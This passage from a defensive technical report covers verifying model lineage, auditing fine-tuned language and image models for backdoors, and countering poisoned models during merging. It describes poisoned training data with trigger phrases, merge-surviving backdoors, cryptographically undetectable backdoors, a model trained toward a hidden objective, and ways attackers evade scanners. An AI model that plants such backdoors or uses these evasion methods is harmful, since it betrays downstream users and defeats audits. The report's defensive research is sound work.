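| Control C | 35% | 7.7 |

The z-value is the difference between two agreement rates divided by its standard error. For control A,

> z = (0.52 − 0.41) / √(2 × 0.465 × 0.535 / 1,000) ≈ 4.9

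where 0.465 is the average of the two rates and 0.535 is 1 minus that average. If the two true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in a million tests. Several comparisons give chance several opportunities, so Nikolić and colleagues tighten the threshold with a standard method, the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With three controls, the smallest of the three probabilities must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05. All three pass easily.

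If control A had agreed with the suspect on 50% of prompts, the z-value would be 0.9 and the test would not confirm the claim. With 10,000 prompts, the same two-point gap would give a z-value of 2.8, and the test would confirm the claim. More prompts let the test detect smaller similarities, which may come from shared training data rather than descent.

The same trade-off appeared in experiments on more than 600 Hugging Face models. In the main version of the test, the program picked the parent from all the base models in the collection. Precision is the share of its reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true derivations that it found.

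| Collection | 500 prompts: precision / recall | 1,000 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 base models and their descendants, 1 to 4 billion weights | 100% / 81% | 99% / 86% | 98% / 89% |
| 57 base models and their descendants, under 1 billion weights | 95% / 56% | 94% / 68% | 92% / 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall 80% to 90%. A downloader's task is usually easier, because the model card names one base to test. In that case precision was close to 100% and recall was about the same as before, so a positive result is good evidence that the model card names the right base.

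A negative result is much weaker evidence. Suppose that 1,000 models claim a certain base and 20 of the claims are false. With a recall of 85%, the test will fail to confirm about 147 of the 980 true claims. Even if it rejects all 20 false ones, only 20 of the 167 unconfirmed claims (12%) will be false. A negative result is therefore a reason to ask the publisher or try a different test, not to accuse anyone.

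The test's precision also depends heavily on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four random controls, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included specialised medical and coding models. Two coding models resemble each other more than either resembles a general chatbot, so testing a coding model against general controls will produce false findings of ancestry. The experiments assumed that publishers were not trying to defeat the test.

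### Testing ancestry from the weights

Anyone who has downloaded two open models can compare their weights directly. This avoids an ambiguity in the output test, because a network trained from scratch to imitate another model's answers (distillation) may behave like a descendant although it inherited no weights. The difference matters for merging, which works only when the models share a base.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares the blocks that make up most modern networks. Each block calculates a correction and adds it to its input. The method multiplies each block's weight matrices together to get one square matrix. Training tends to produce a similar pattern along the diagonal of that matrix in every model, related or not, so the method subtracts the diagonal's average from each diagonal entry and compares only what is left.

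An invented example with two-by-two matrices shows why. The rows of each matrix are separated by a slash.

| Model | Product of the block's matrices | Average of the diagonal | What is left | Similarity to A before subtracting | Similarity to A after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 / 0, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 / 0, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, unrelated | 3, −2 / 0, 1 | 2 | 1, −2 / 0, −1 | 0.64 | 0 |
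| C, fine-tuned from A | 3.1, 0.9 / 0.1, 1.1 | 2.1 | 1, 0.9 / 0.1, −1 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The similarity measure is cosine similarity, which Zhang and colleagues also applied to task vectors. Before the subtraction, B looks fairly similar to A only because both have large numbers on the diagonal. After the subtraction, B no longer resembles A, while C still matches A almost perfectly.

The method pairs up the blocks of the two models and averages the pairs' similarities into one score. It counts the models as related if this score is higher than any of the base model's scores with a set of independently trained models.

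In the main language-model experiment, every descendant scored at least 0.855 and every unrelated model at most 0.004. The descendants included fine-tuned, quantized and pruned models (pruning sets many weights to zero), and the unrelated models included distilled copies. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, was therefore 1.0. But these networks had only about 30 million weights, and the 45 pairs came from three original models.

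Thakur and Khoury ran a test closer to a downloader's situation, using public models. They compared Meta's LLaMA-2-7B with ten others of the same architecture and classified all ten correctly.

| Model compared with LLaMA-2-7B | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Descendant | 0.996 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | Descendant | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama-7B, after long further training on code | Descendant | 0.336 |
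| OpenLLaMA-7B | Independent | 0.0004 |
| Six others | Independent | within 0.00005 of zero |

The paper's text puts all seven independent models within 0.00005 of zero, but its table shows OpenLLaMA-7B outside that range. The error doesn't change the verdict, since even CodeLlama's score is 840 times higher. The small sample is a more serious limit. With seven independent models for comparison, the method guarantees only that an eighth would be misclassified at most one time in eight, and only if it is comparable to the others. The real error rate may be far lower, but ten models are too few to establish that.

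Simpler comparisons also work on undisguised models. Plain cosine similarity of the weights reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the same clean benchmarks. But someone can shuffle the order of a network's internal units, which moves the weights around without changing the outputs. On derivatives of four public models, this shuffling made plain cosine similarity lose more than 93% of its signal. Thakur and Khoury's score did not change, because multiplying the matrices cancels out the shuffling.

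An attacker can defeat the new score. In one experiment on small networks, an attacker brought a model's score down to the threshold by giving up 1.5% in performance, but had to give up 12% to hide its ancestry reliably. The method also works only on two models of the same depth and width, and it doesn't show which came first.

### Working out which model came first

Ogawa and colleagues try to work out which model descends from which, and so reconstruct a whole family tree. Their method needs only the probability that each model assigns to a given text, not the models' weights. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to that task's training examples, and models derived from it inherit the increase. A model should therefore show an increase over its true parent on exactly one task.

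Suppose model M comes from a base model that someone fine-tuned first on mathematics and then on translation. The invented figures below show how much higher M's average log probability is on each task than that of each of four possible parents.

| Possible parent of M | Mathematics | Translation | Summarising | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematics model (true parent) | 0 | +0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
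| The base model | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A summarising model made from the base | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| A summarising model made from M | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The score is the largest improvement minus either the second-largest improvement or the size of the largest decline, whichever is greater. The program calculates it for every ordered pair of models, then finds the tree with the highest total score.

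On 25 trees of seven or nine models, this method, TRACE-Edge, found the correct parent 74% of the time when it could use the original training examples. With other examples of the same tasks, accuracy fell to 55.8%, and on the trees that started from Llama-3.1-8B it was 23.3%, compared with about 17% for guessing. Someone checking a stranger's model will rarely have the original examples.

The experiments also assumed that the tester knew the root of the tree and every task, and that no model was missing. They excluded merged models, since a merge has several parents and does not fit in a tree. For open models, comparing weights works better. When Ogawa and colleagues measured the distance between weights, they recovered every parent–child link in every tree, but not the direction of the links. A developer with the weights can do the same and use upload dates as a rough guide to which model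 came first.

### A backdoored model that passes every check

In a hypothetical case, a software company fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about contracts. It uses 50,000 examples, some from its own lawyers and some from a public collection. A stranger has added 500 examples to the public collection, and in each of them an odd phrase is followed by the answer that a clause is enforceable. The company does not notice, and it publishes the model with an accurate model card, a list of both datasets with their hashes, and a signature made with its own key.

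The model passes its provenance checks but still calls a clause enforceable whenever the trigger phrase appears. A downloader finds that the hashes match, the signature belongs to the company, and every entry in the build record is true. A lineage test confirms that the weights descend from Llama-3.1-8B.

A dishonest company would get the same results from these checks, because a publisher can hide a backdoor in a model without lying about the model's origin. Attacks such as BadMerging and Merge Hijacking require the malicious model to come from the stated base, since a model from a different base would ruin the merge.

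These checks still help the downloader. The signature shows which company released the model, and the company cannot plausibly deny it or replace the file unnoticed. That deters an identifiable business far more than an anonymous account holder. If the fault is discovered, investigators can use the data list to trace it to the public collection, and lineage tests can help them find other models that inherited it.

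Provenance checks are also good at exposing a substitute. If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J, and users had insisted on EleutherAI's signature, the altered copy would have failed the signature check. A lineage test would not have caught it, because the copy did descend from GPT-J.

A confirmed base model is probably the most useful result of these checks for someone about to search a model for hidden behaviour. Some backdoor detectors compare a model's weights with those of its base, and Ogawa and colleagues note that one such detector works less well without the base's weights. If the comparison uses the wrong base, an ordinary fine-tune could look as if somebody had changed every weight.

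## Auditing behaviour before a model is used

A behavioural audit searches for hidden behaviour that a model shows only when somebody types a trigger, which cannot be discovered just by knowing who published the model and which base it came from. A single input is enough to set off the behaviour, and the auditor, unlike the attacker, has to look for it among all possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² different sequences of five tokens, and a program that tried a million of them every second would need about a billion years. Every practical audit therefore has to narrow the search, and an attacker who knows how it does so may be able to evade it.

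### What a run of passed tests proves

Suppose a model passes every one of *n* tests. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because the tests may have missed the failures by luck. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

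This is the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence.

| Tests passed, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. The contract model in the earlier example calls a clause enforceable whenever an odd phrase appears. Suppose a law firm tests it on 3,000 questions from its own files, none of which contains the phrase, and finds no errors. The firm can conclude that the model fails on less than 0.1% of questions like those. But an opponent who writes the phrase into a contract will get the wrong answer nearly every time. Testing another 30,000 questions from the same files would lower the limit about tenfold without making the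 opponent's attack any less likely to work.

### Task and safety tests

The easiest audit is to send the model prompts and read the answers, which can be done without access to the weights. An auditor can combine private questions about the task, a standard set of harmful requests and some known jailbreaks, then compare the answers with the base model's answers to the same prompts.

These tests detect damaged models and models that are easy to misuse in general. They can also reveal a hidden behaviour with a common trigger if the auditor reads the answers as well as scoring them. For example, anyone who read a few product-review summaries from the poisoned text generator of Suri and colleagues would have seen the phishing links. Pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as a brand name, a date or the user's nationality, can also help reveal hidden behaviour. If the two answers differ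 greatly, the difference is worth investigating.

A behavioural audit will almost certainly miss rare triggers, as benchmarks do. A good safety score is not evidence that a model has none, as the malicious Llama model of Chen and colleagues showed.

### Comparing the weights with the base model's

An auditor who has the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base can examine what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this in four steps:

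1. Calculate the task vector for two matrices in each layer.
2. Split each matrix of changes into separate directions, ordered by size, and keep the 20 largest. (The technique is called singular value decomposition.)
3. Run ordinary conversations through the model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest similarity between it and the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text.
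4. Flag any later input that falls outside a recorded range.

The method relies on the largest directions capturing the most prominent effects of fine-tuning. When a backdoor is one of those effects, as it often is, the trigger produces an unusually strong or weak value along the backdoor's direction.

The tests covered nine combinations of training method and trigger. In all of them, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests.

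| How the attacker trained the backdoor | Triggered completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, five kinds of trigger | 100% for four kinds, 67% for the fifth | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93% to 100% | about 0.6% |
| Poisoned human feedback, one kind of trigger | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The paper's text reports 93% to 100% for all nine cases, but the rate for one was 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this rate was low because the trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the ordinary conversations. When they repeated the test with rarer trigger words, the method flagged 53% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer, up from 27%. But the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common trigger words explain little of the low rate.

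False alarms become rarer as the method processes more ordinary text. After *n* − 1 ordinary inputs, the next has a 2/*n* chance of setting a new minimum or maximum along any one direction. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, the limit is 4%. The measured rates were lower, which would happen if the same inputs tend to be extreme in several directions.

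This makes the method good for monitoring a model in use but less helpful for auditing it beforehand. It flags a triggered input only when one arrives, so an auditor who never supplies the trigger will see nothing unusual. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this limit, and also that an informed attacker could defeat the comparison by shuffling the network's internal units. But shuffling would make the model look very far from its base, which is itself a warning sign. When they used only the fine-tuned weights, detection was perfect on some models and close to guessing on others.

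A more ambitious method tries to read the trigger from the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weights point to it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. The test used two small models of roughly 350 million weights each. By the rule of three, 14 successes are compatible with a miss rate as high as about 20%.

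The same paper then tested an attacker who knew which parts of the network the method examines, and the method found none of that attacker's 16 backdoors. In the eight models where the attacker used random noise as a disguise, the trigger still worked every time. The result of 14 out of 14 therefore shows only how the method performs against attackers who are not trying to avoid it.

### Comparing activations with a reference model

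*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the suspect model with a reference model that the auditor trains. The auditor takes a public model assumed to be clean, which may come from a different family, and fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs a larger and more varied set of prompts through both models and reads the prompts on which they differ most.

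Prompts merely related to the trigger also produce large differences. One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Less obsessive prompts about the books also produced large differences, though far smaller than those from the trigger. An auditor who saw several of these prompts near the top of the list would know which subject to explore.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored the lists from 0 to 1 by how near the top the relevant prompts were. For the first ten places, the eight models with backdoors scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on whichever of two measures gave the better separation. A random order would score about 0.01 to 0.02. They also tried training a model to evade the method, and report that this did not work without weakening the backdoor.

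How well this would work on a stranger's model depends on the prompts used. The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, and the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string of characters. The method also takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run, and it gives the auditor a ranked list of odd prompts, most of which may have innocent explanations.

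### Reconstructing the trigger: image models

Another approach works backwards from the backdoor's effect. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is the best-known early example. For each class an image model recognises, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the attacker's target class, so the pattern for that class should be unusually small.

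Suppose the smallest patterns for five classes cover 60, 55, 58, 62 and 12 pixels. The median is 58, and the distances from it are 2, 3, 0, 4 and 46, with a median of 3. Neural Cleanse multiplies that median distance by a standard factor of about 1.48, which gives 4.4. The fifth class has an anomaly index of 46 ÷ 4.4, or about 10, and any index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models made with BadMerging, their attack designed to survive merging. They tested two attacker's tasks, one with everyday objects and the other with 100 ImageNet classes.

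| Model tested | Clean | Backdoor for the attacker's own task | Backdoor for another contributor's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, before merging | 1.16 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| ImageNet classes, before merging | 0.89 | 1.57 | 0.98 |
| Everyday objects, after merging | 0.89 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet classes, after merging | 1.48 | 0.94 | 1.78 |

The eight backdoored models averaged about 1.2, and none reached 2. Lowering the alarm threshold to 1.5 would catch three of them, but one clean model scored 1.48, so a developer who did this should expect false alarms. Detection may have failed because BadMerging's trigger exploits a weakness already present in the clean base model. If similar patterns exist for many classes, the target class does not stand out.

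A newer detector, MM-BD, did no better. It looks for a class that the model can favour by an abnormally wide margin, and flags the model when the p-value is below 0.05. The backdoored models' p-values ranged from 0.34 to 0.72. The lowest p-value in the experiment, 0.28, came from a clean model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried Scale-up, which examines each incoming image once the merged model is in use. Even when set strictly enough to reject 10% of clean images, it missed an average of 43.5% of triggered images. These results cover only image classifiers and one family of attacks, but a developer who merges such models should not treat a pass from any of the three methods as reassuring.

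### Reconstructing the trigger: language models

Neural Cleanse tries every possible answer in turn, which is practical for a hundred classes but not for a language model that can write anything. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid the full search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and it involves no training:

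1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in these outputs. A trigger should be among them because it appeared in every poisoned example.
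3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects. With a real trigger, the model pays little attention to the trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs greatly from its normal answer.

The result is a ranked list of possible triggers, which the auditor can try out.

An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random parts of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, which had 270 million weights, a single token worked about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion weights usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with a partial trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that other words could replace the original trigger,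 and that its position in the prompt hardly mattered.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had a backdoor producing a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger from most of six models that wrote insecure code. AI News reports that it outperformed two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, even though ICLScan required the harmful behaviour as an input.

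Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even with no false alarms among them, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 20%. Microsoft created the backdoors itself by ordinary fine-tuning, so the 88% detection rate may not apply to backdoors built to survive merging or to avoid this scanner.

One outside test casts doubt on the first step. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised examples in a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence of any. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a request, such as a user disclosing emotional distress, so there may be no fixed phrase for the model to repeat. They had also trained these models not to react to similar but harmless requests, which should make an approximate trigger less useful. They found that their own method could strengthen the evidence of memorisation, so an auditor might benefit from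 using both methods.

Some triggers have two parts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs one phrase in the operator's instructions and another in the user's message. An auditor who finds one phrase and tests it alone will see the model behave normally.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, may miss other kinds, and has not been tried on models that also process images or sound. It cannot examine models available only through an online service.

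### Investigators and interpretability tools

The most demanding audits have people or AI systems investigate a model at length, often with tools that show what happens inside the network. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. Someone who downloads a stranger's model has the weights but usually not the training data, so they are in a weaker position than the successful teams. Haselhorst and colleagues call this kind of audit feasible but labour-intensive.

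AI models can do some of the reading in an audit. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through three popular open models and collected the ones that were most extreme along each direction of weight change. GPT-5.1 then summarised what each set had in common. The researchers examined some of the summaries, which suggested that Alibaba's Qwen had learned to use emoji more than the other two models. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

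That is a real discovery about a model whose training data are private, but emoji appear in ordinary conversations, unlike a rare trigger. The method also missed some common subjects. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples the researchers sampled, yet none of the OLMo summaries mentioned politics. They point out that training on a subject does not necessarily change a model's behaviour much.

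Finding a trigger with such tools is harder. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. The researchers searched for internal changes that would produce the harmful action, then compared them with features a separate tool had identified in the network. This worked on simple demonstration models but failed on more realistic ones.

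Recognising a triggered prompt is easier than finding the trigger. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, although they had not been trained on the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan had less success with similar probes on another model. Their probes separated harmful from harmless requests, but could not perfectly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. In both cases, somebody still had to supply triggered prompts.

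### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools cannot remove the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In their first construction, the backdoor activates only when one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. The attacker holds the private key, so they can turn any input into one that triggers the backdoor. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from the clean one. Guessing part of the trigger does not help, because a nearly correct signature is still invalid.

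An auditor with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. The second construction avoids this for certain simple networks built on random features. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used to generate the features, and no efficient test can then distinguish the finished weights from untampered ones, even if the auditor also has the training data.

The proofs mean that no scanner can certify every possible model as free of backdoors, but they do not show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. The second construction covers special kinds of network, not a fine-tuned Llama model. An attacker who simply trains a model on examples containing a trigger has no cryptographic guarantee that the backdoor will go undetected, and may leave the memorised text, approximate triggers and altered weights that current scanners look for. The proofs also do not show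 that such a backdoor would survive merging. For most developers, attackers who adapt to a known scanner are a more immediate concern than attackers who use cryptography.

### What an alarm means

A scanner's alarms can be wrong far more often than its error rate suggests, because backdoored models are rare. To use invented rates, suppose a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones, and one in 100,000 of a hub's 3 million models has a backdoor. The scanner would flag 27 backdoored models and about 30,000 clean ones.

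If a hub hosts 3 million models and 30 of them are malicious, a scanner that detects 90% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would catch 27 malicious models, miss three, and flag about 30,000 clean ones. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct. At an hour per alarm, investigating them all would take one full-time employee more than 15 years.

A second scanner with the same rates would reduce the false alarms to about 300 and still catch 24 of the 30 bad models, but only if the two scanners' errors were independent. Two scanners that look for the same kind of trace will probably miss the same models.

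A team choosing a model faces a different calculation. It scans perhaps ten models, and the share of bad ones on its shortlist may differ from the share on the hub. It could be higher, because attackers want their models to be shortlisted, or lower, because the team has already rejected unknown publishers. The general formula is

> chance that an alarm is correct = (share bad × detection rate) / (share bad × detection rate + share clean × false-alarm rate)

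| Share of models that are bad | Chance that an alarm is correct | Chance that a model with no alarm is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (the hub) | 0.09% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (a shortlist) | 8% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 (a riskier shortlist) | 48% | about 1 in 1,000 |

Even on the riskier shortlist, an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true, so the team should not accuse the publisher. It can still reject the model, because it can easily choose the next one on the list. If all ten models are clean, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%.

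The last column looks reassuring mainly because bad models were rare to begin with. Its figures also depend on the scanner detecting 90% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. If an attacker has adapted to the scanner, the detection rate could be close to zero, and the absence of an alarm would be almost no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

### What an audit report should state

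A report that simply calls a model "safe" or "clean" claims more than any of these methods can establish. Somebody who reads it months later, perhaps after an incident, needs to know what the auditor examined and how:

- **The model.** Give the commit hash and file hashes, the base model and how the auditor confirmed it. State whether the audit covered the downloaded model, a quantized copy or the finished merge, because some backdoors work only after merging.
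- **The access.** State whether the auditor had the weights, the base model's weights, the training data or only the ability to send prompts.
- **The tests.** Give the number of prompts, where they came from and how many failed. If none failed, give the upper limit from the rule of three and describe the inputs to which it applies.
- **The scanners.** Name each one, with its version and settings. Give its measured detection and false-alarm rates, the number and kind of models behind those rates, and whether anyone has tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked.
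- **The gaps.** List the kinds of trigger and output that the methods cannot detect, and any odd result that the auditor could not explain.
- **The effort.** Give the date, the auditor's name and the time spent, since a week's search that finds nothing is better evidence than an hour's.

For the contract model, an honest summary might read:

> We tested the exact version listed above on 3,000 contract questions from our own files and found no wrong answers, so we expect it to fail on less than 0.1% of similar questions. A scanner that works best on fixed triggers with fixed outputs found no triggers. We did not have the training data, and we have not tested the model after merging. Both checks could have missed a rare trigger, or one that depends on the meaning of a clause.

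## Merging with a doubtful model and testing the result

A model can pass every check and still worry a developer, perhaps because its publisher is unknown or a scanner raised an alarm nobody could explain. The developer can leave the model out of the merge, train a replacement, merge the model with a smaller coefficient, or merge it and apply a defence. Leaving it out is the most reliable choice, because the published defences remove some backdoors almost completely but barely affect others, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell which has happened.

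### What each choice costs

In this example, a company is merging three fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, one each for contracts, translation and summarising, and doubts the contract model. The accuracies are invented.

| Choice | Contract questions answered correctly | Effect on a backdoor in the contract model |
|---|---|---|
| Merge it with a coefficient of 0.3 | 84% | A backdoor built for merging probably survives |
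| Leave it out | 71% | The backdoor never enters the merge |
| Train a small model in-house | 77% | The backdoor never enters, but poisoned training data could add another |
| Lower the coefficient to 0.1 | 76% | An ordinary backdoor probably fails, but one built for merging may not |
| Merge it at 0.3 and apply a defence | 80% | Depends on the attack and the defence |

Leaving the model out lowers the company's score on contracts by 13 points but does not lower its scores on the other tasks. It does not protect against triggers that exploit a weakness in the public base model. In BadMerging's tests, such triggers partly worked even when every contributor was honest. Training a replacement requires labelled examples, computing time and someone to check the data.

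Lowering the merging coefficient weakens both the useful skill and the backdoor. In the earlier invented example, a coefficient of 0.1 gives the ordinary backdoor a margin of −3.3, so it fails, but the backdoor made for merging has a margin of +0.75 and still works.

Real measurements show the same contrast. *Backdoor Vectors* merged one backdoored image model with nine clean ones for the same task, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The older BadNets attack succeeded on less than 0.3% of triggered images, while BadMerging succeeded on 27% with the CIFAR100 image collection and 84% with ImageNet100. The merged models stayed accurate because the nine clean models had the same skill. In the company's merge, only the contract model has the skill, so a very low coefficient would remove most of it, as happened when Yuan and colleagues reduced the share of their malicious model.

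### Subtracting a backdoor from the weights

A developer who lacks the matching clean model cannot calculate the exact backdoor vector to subtract. *Backdoor Vectors* therefore proposes estimating it from a backdoor that the developer makes:

1. Choose any suitable image collection and a simple trigger, such as a white square.
2. Fine-tune the base model on the collection twice, once normally and once with the white-square backdoor.
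3. Subtract the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's. The result is a stand-in for the unknown backdoor.
4. Subtract a multiple of this stand-in from the merged model:

> repaired weights = merged weights − strength × stand-in backdoor vector

The developer needs data for the two training runs but doesn't have to know the attacker's trigger, target or data, or which contributor is malicious. The method relies on different backdoors changing the weights in similar ways. Across three image collections, the cosine similarity between BadMerging's and BadNets' vectors ranged from 0.50 to 0.67.

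That is a strong resemblance, but it leaves most of the backdoor in place. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, subtracting the best possible multiple of one from the other still leaves

> √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8

of its length. Attack success need not fall in proportion to length, but the measured reductions were also modest. The strengthened attack in the table is the paper's own, and combines several backdoor vectors into one that survives merging better.

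| Attack and image collection | Success before subtraction | Success after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, CIFAR100 | 27.3% | 20.7% | −0.2 points |
| BadMerging, ImageNet100 | 84.0% | 66.8% | −0.4 points |
| Strengthened attack, CIFAR100 | 97.2% | 94.7% | −0.1 points |
| Strengthened attack, ImageNet100 | 99.99% | 99.8% | −0.4 points |

The subtraction barely reduces accuracy, but an attack that works on two thirds of triggered images is still dangerous. The experiments covered only image classifiers related to CLIP, and the paper leaves open whether the method would work on large language models.

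### Correcting the features

The same weights in a network may serve both a backdoor and a useful skill, which makes it hard to remove the backdoor by editing the weights directly. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, look instead at the features, the numbers the network computes from an image before a final step chooses the class. Their method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), trains an extra model to counteract the backdoor and includes that model in the merge.

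The method uses a regularity in models fine-tuned from the same base. If a developer mixes the weights of two such models, the features of the mixture are close to the same mixture of the two models' features:

> features of the mixed model ≈ (1 − α) × features of the merged model + α × features of the extra model

Here α is the extra model's share. The approximation can be off by at most

> α(1 − α)/2 × curvature × (distance between the two models' weights)²

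where curvature measures how sharply the features bend as the weights change. The first factor is 0.125 when α is 0.5 and 0.08 when it is 0.2. If the two models are twice as far apart, the limit is four times as high. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the merged model's features into a part that determines the correct class and a part that does not.
2. Learn an image pattern that greatly changes the second part while leaving the first almost as it was. This pattern takes the place of the unknown trigger.
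3. Train the extra model to give correct answers on ordinary images and on images with the pattern. During this training, the program checks the answers of many different mixtures of the two models, not just one.
4. Mix the extra model's task vector into the merged model.

The developer needs clean, labelled images, but does not need to know the trigger or which contributor is malicious. Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection, rather than the contributors' training data.

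Each tested merge combined models for six tasks. The attacker supplied the model for everyday objects and targeted the car task. The comparison includes the subtraction method and PAM, an older defence that trains a model to tolerate small changes in its weights. Accuracy is the average over all six tasks.

| Defence | BadMerging: attack success | BadMerging: accuracy | LoBAM: attack success | LoBAM: accuracy |
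|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% | 86.1% | 58.4% |
| Subtraction | 64.2% | 42.9% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| PAM | 4.4% | 46.7% | 3.1% | 52.2% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 58.7% | 3.8% | 54.5% |

LFPM almost eliminated BadMerging but lowered accuracy by an average of 5 points, and the loss varied widely between tasks. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite photographs and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, but by less than half a point on everyday objects, scenes and pets. A developer who needed the traffic-sign skill might prefer to leave the suspect model out of the merge.

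The subtraction method lost 21 points of accuracy here, compared with less than half a point in its own paper. Part of the gap may be because six different tasks are harder to preserve than ten copies of one task. Less careful tuning of a rival's method may explain more of it, since the results depend heavily on the strength of the subtraction.

Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat LFPM by making the backdoor's features resemble those of clean images. The attack succeeded on 99.96% of triggered images without a defence and on 2.4% with LFPM. This result is encouraging, but the same team designed both the attack and the defence. All these tests also used CLIP image models, so they don't show that LFPM would protect a merge of language models.

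### Diluting a backdoor with other models

Merging can itself be a defence against backdoors. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of a backdoored text classifier with those of other models for the same task. The method requires no clean data, further training or knowledge of the trigger. The other models can have backdoors too, as long as the triggers differ, because each backdoor is then present in only a minority of the models.

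In the main experiment, the researchers made five backdoored versions of the language model BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 test). They averaged each version with the same clean model, then averaged all five with it.

| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | All six averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
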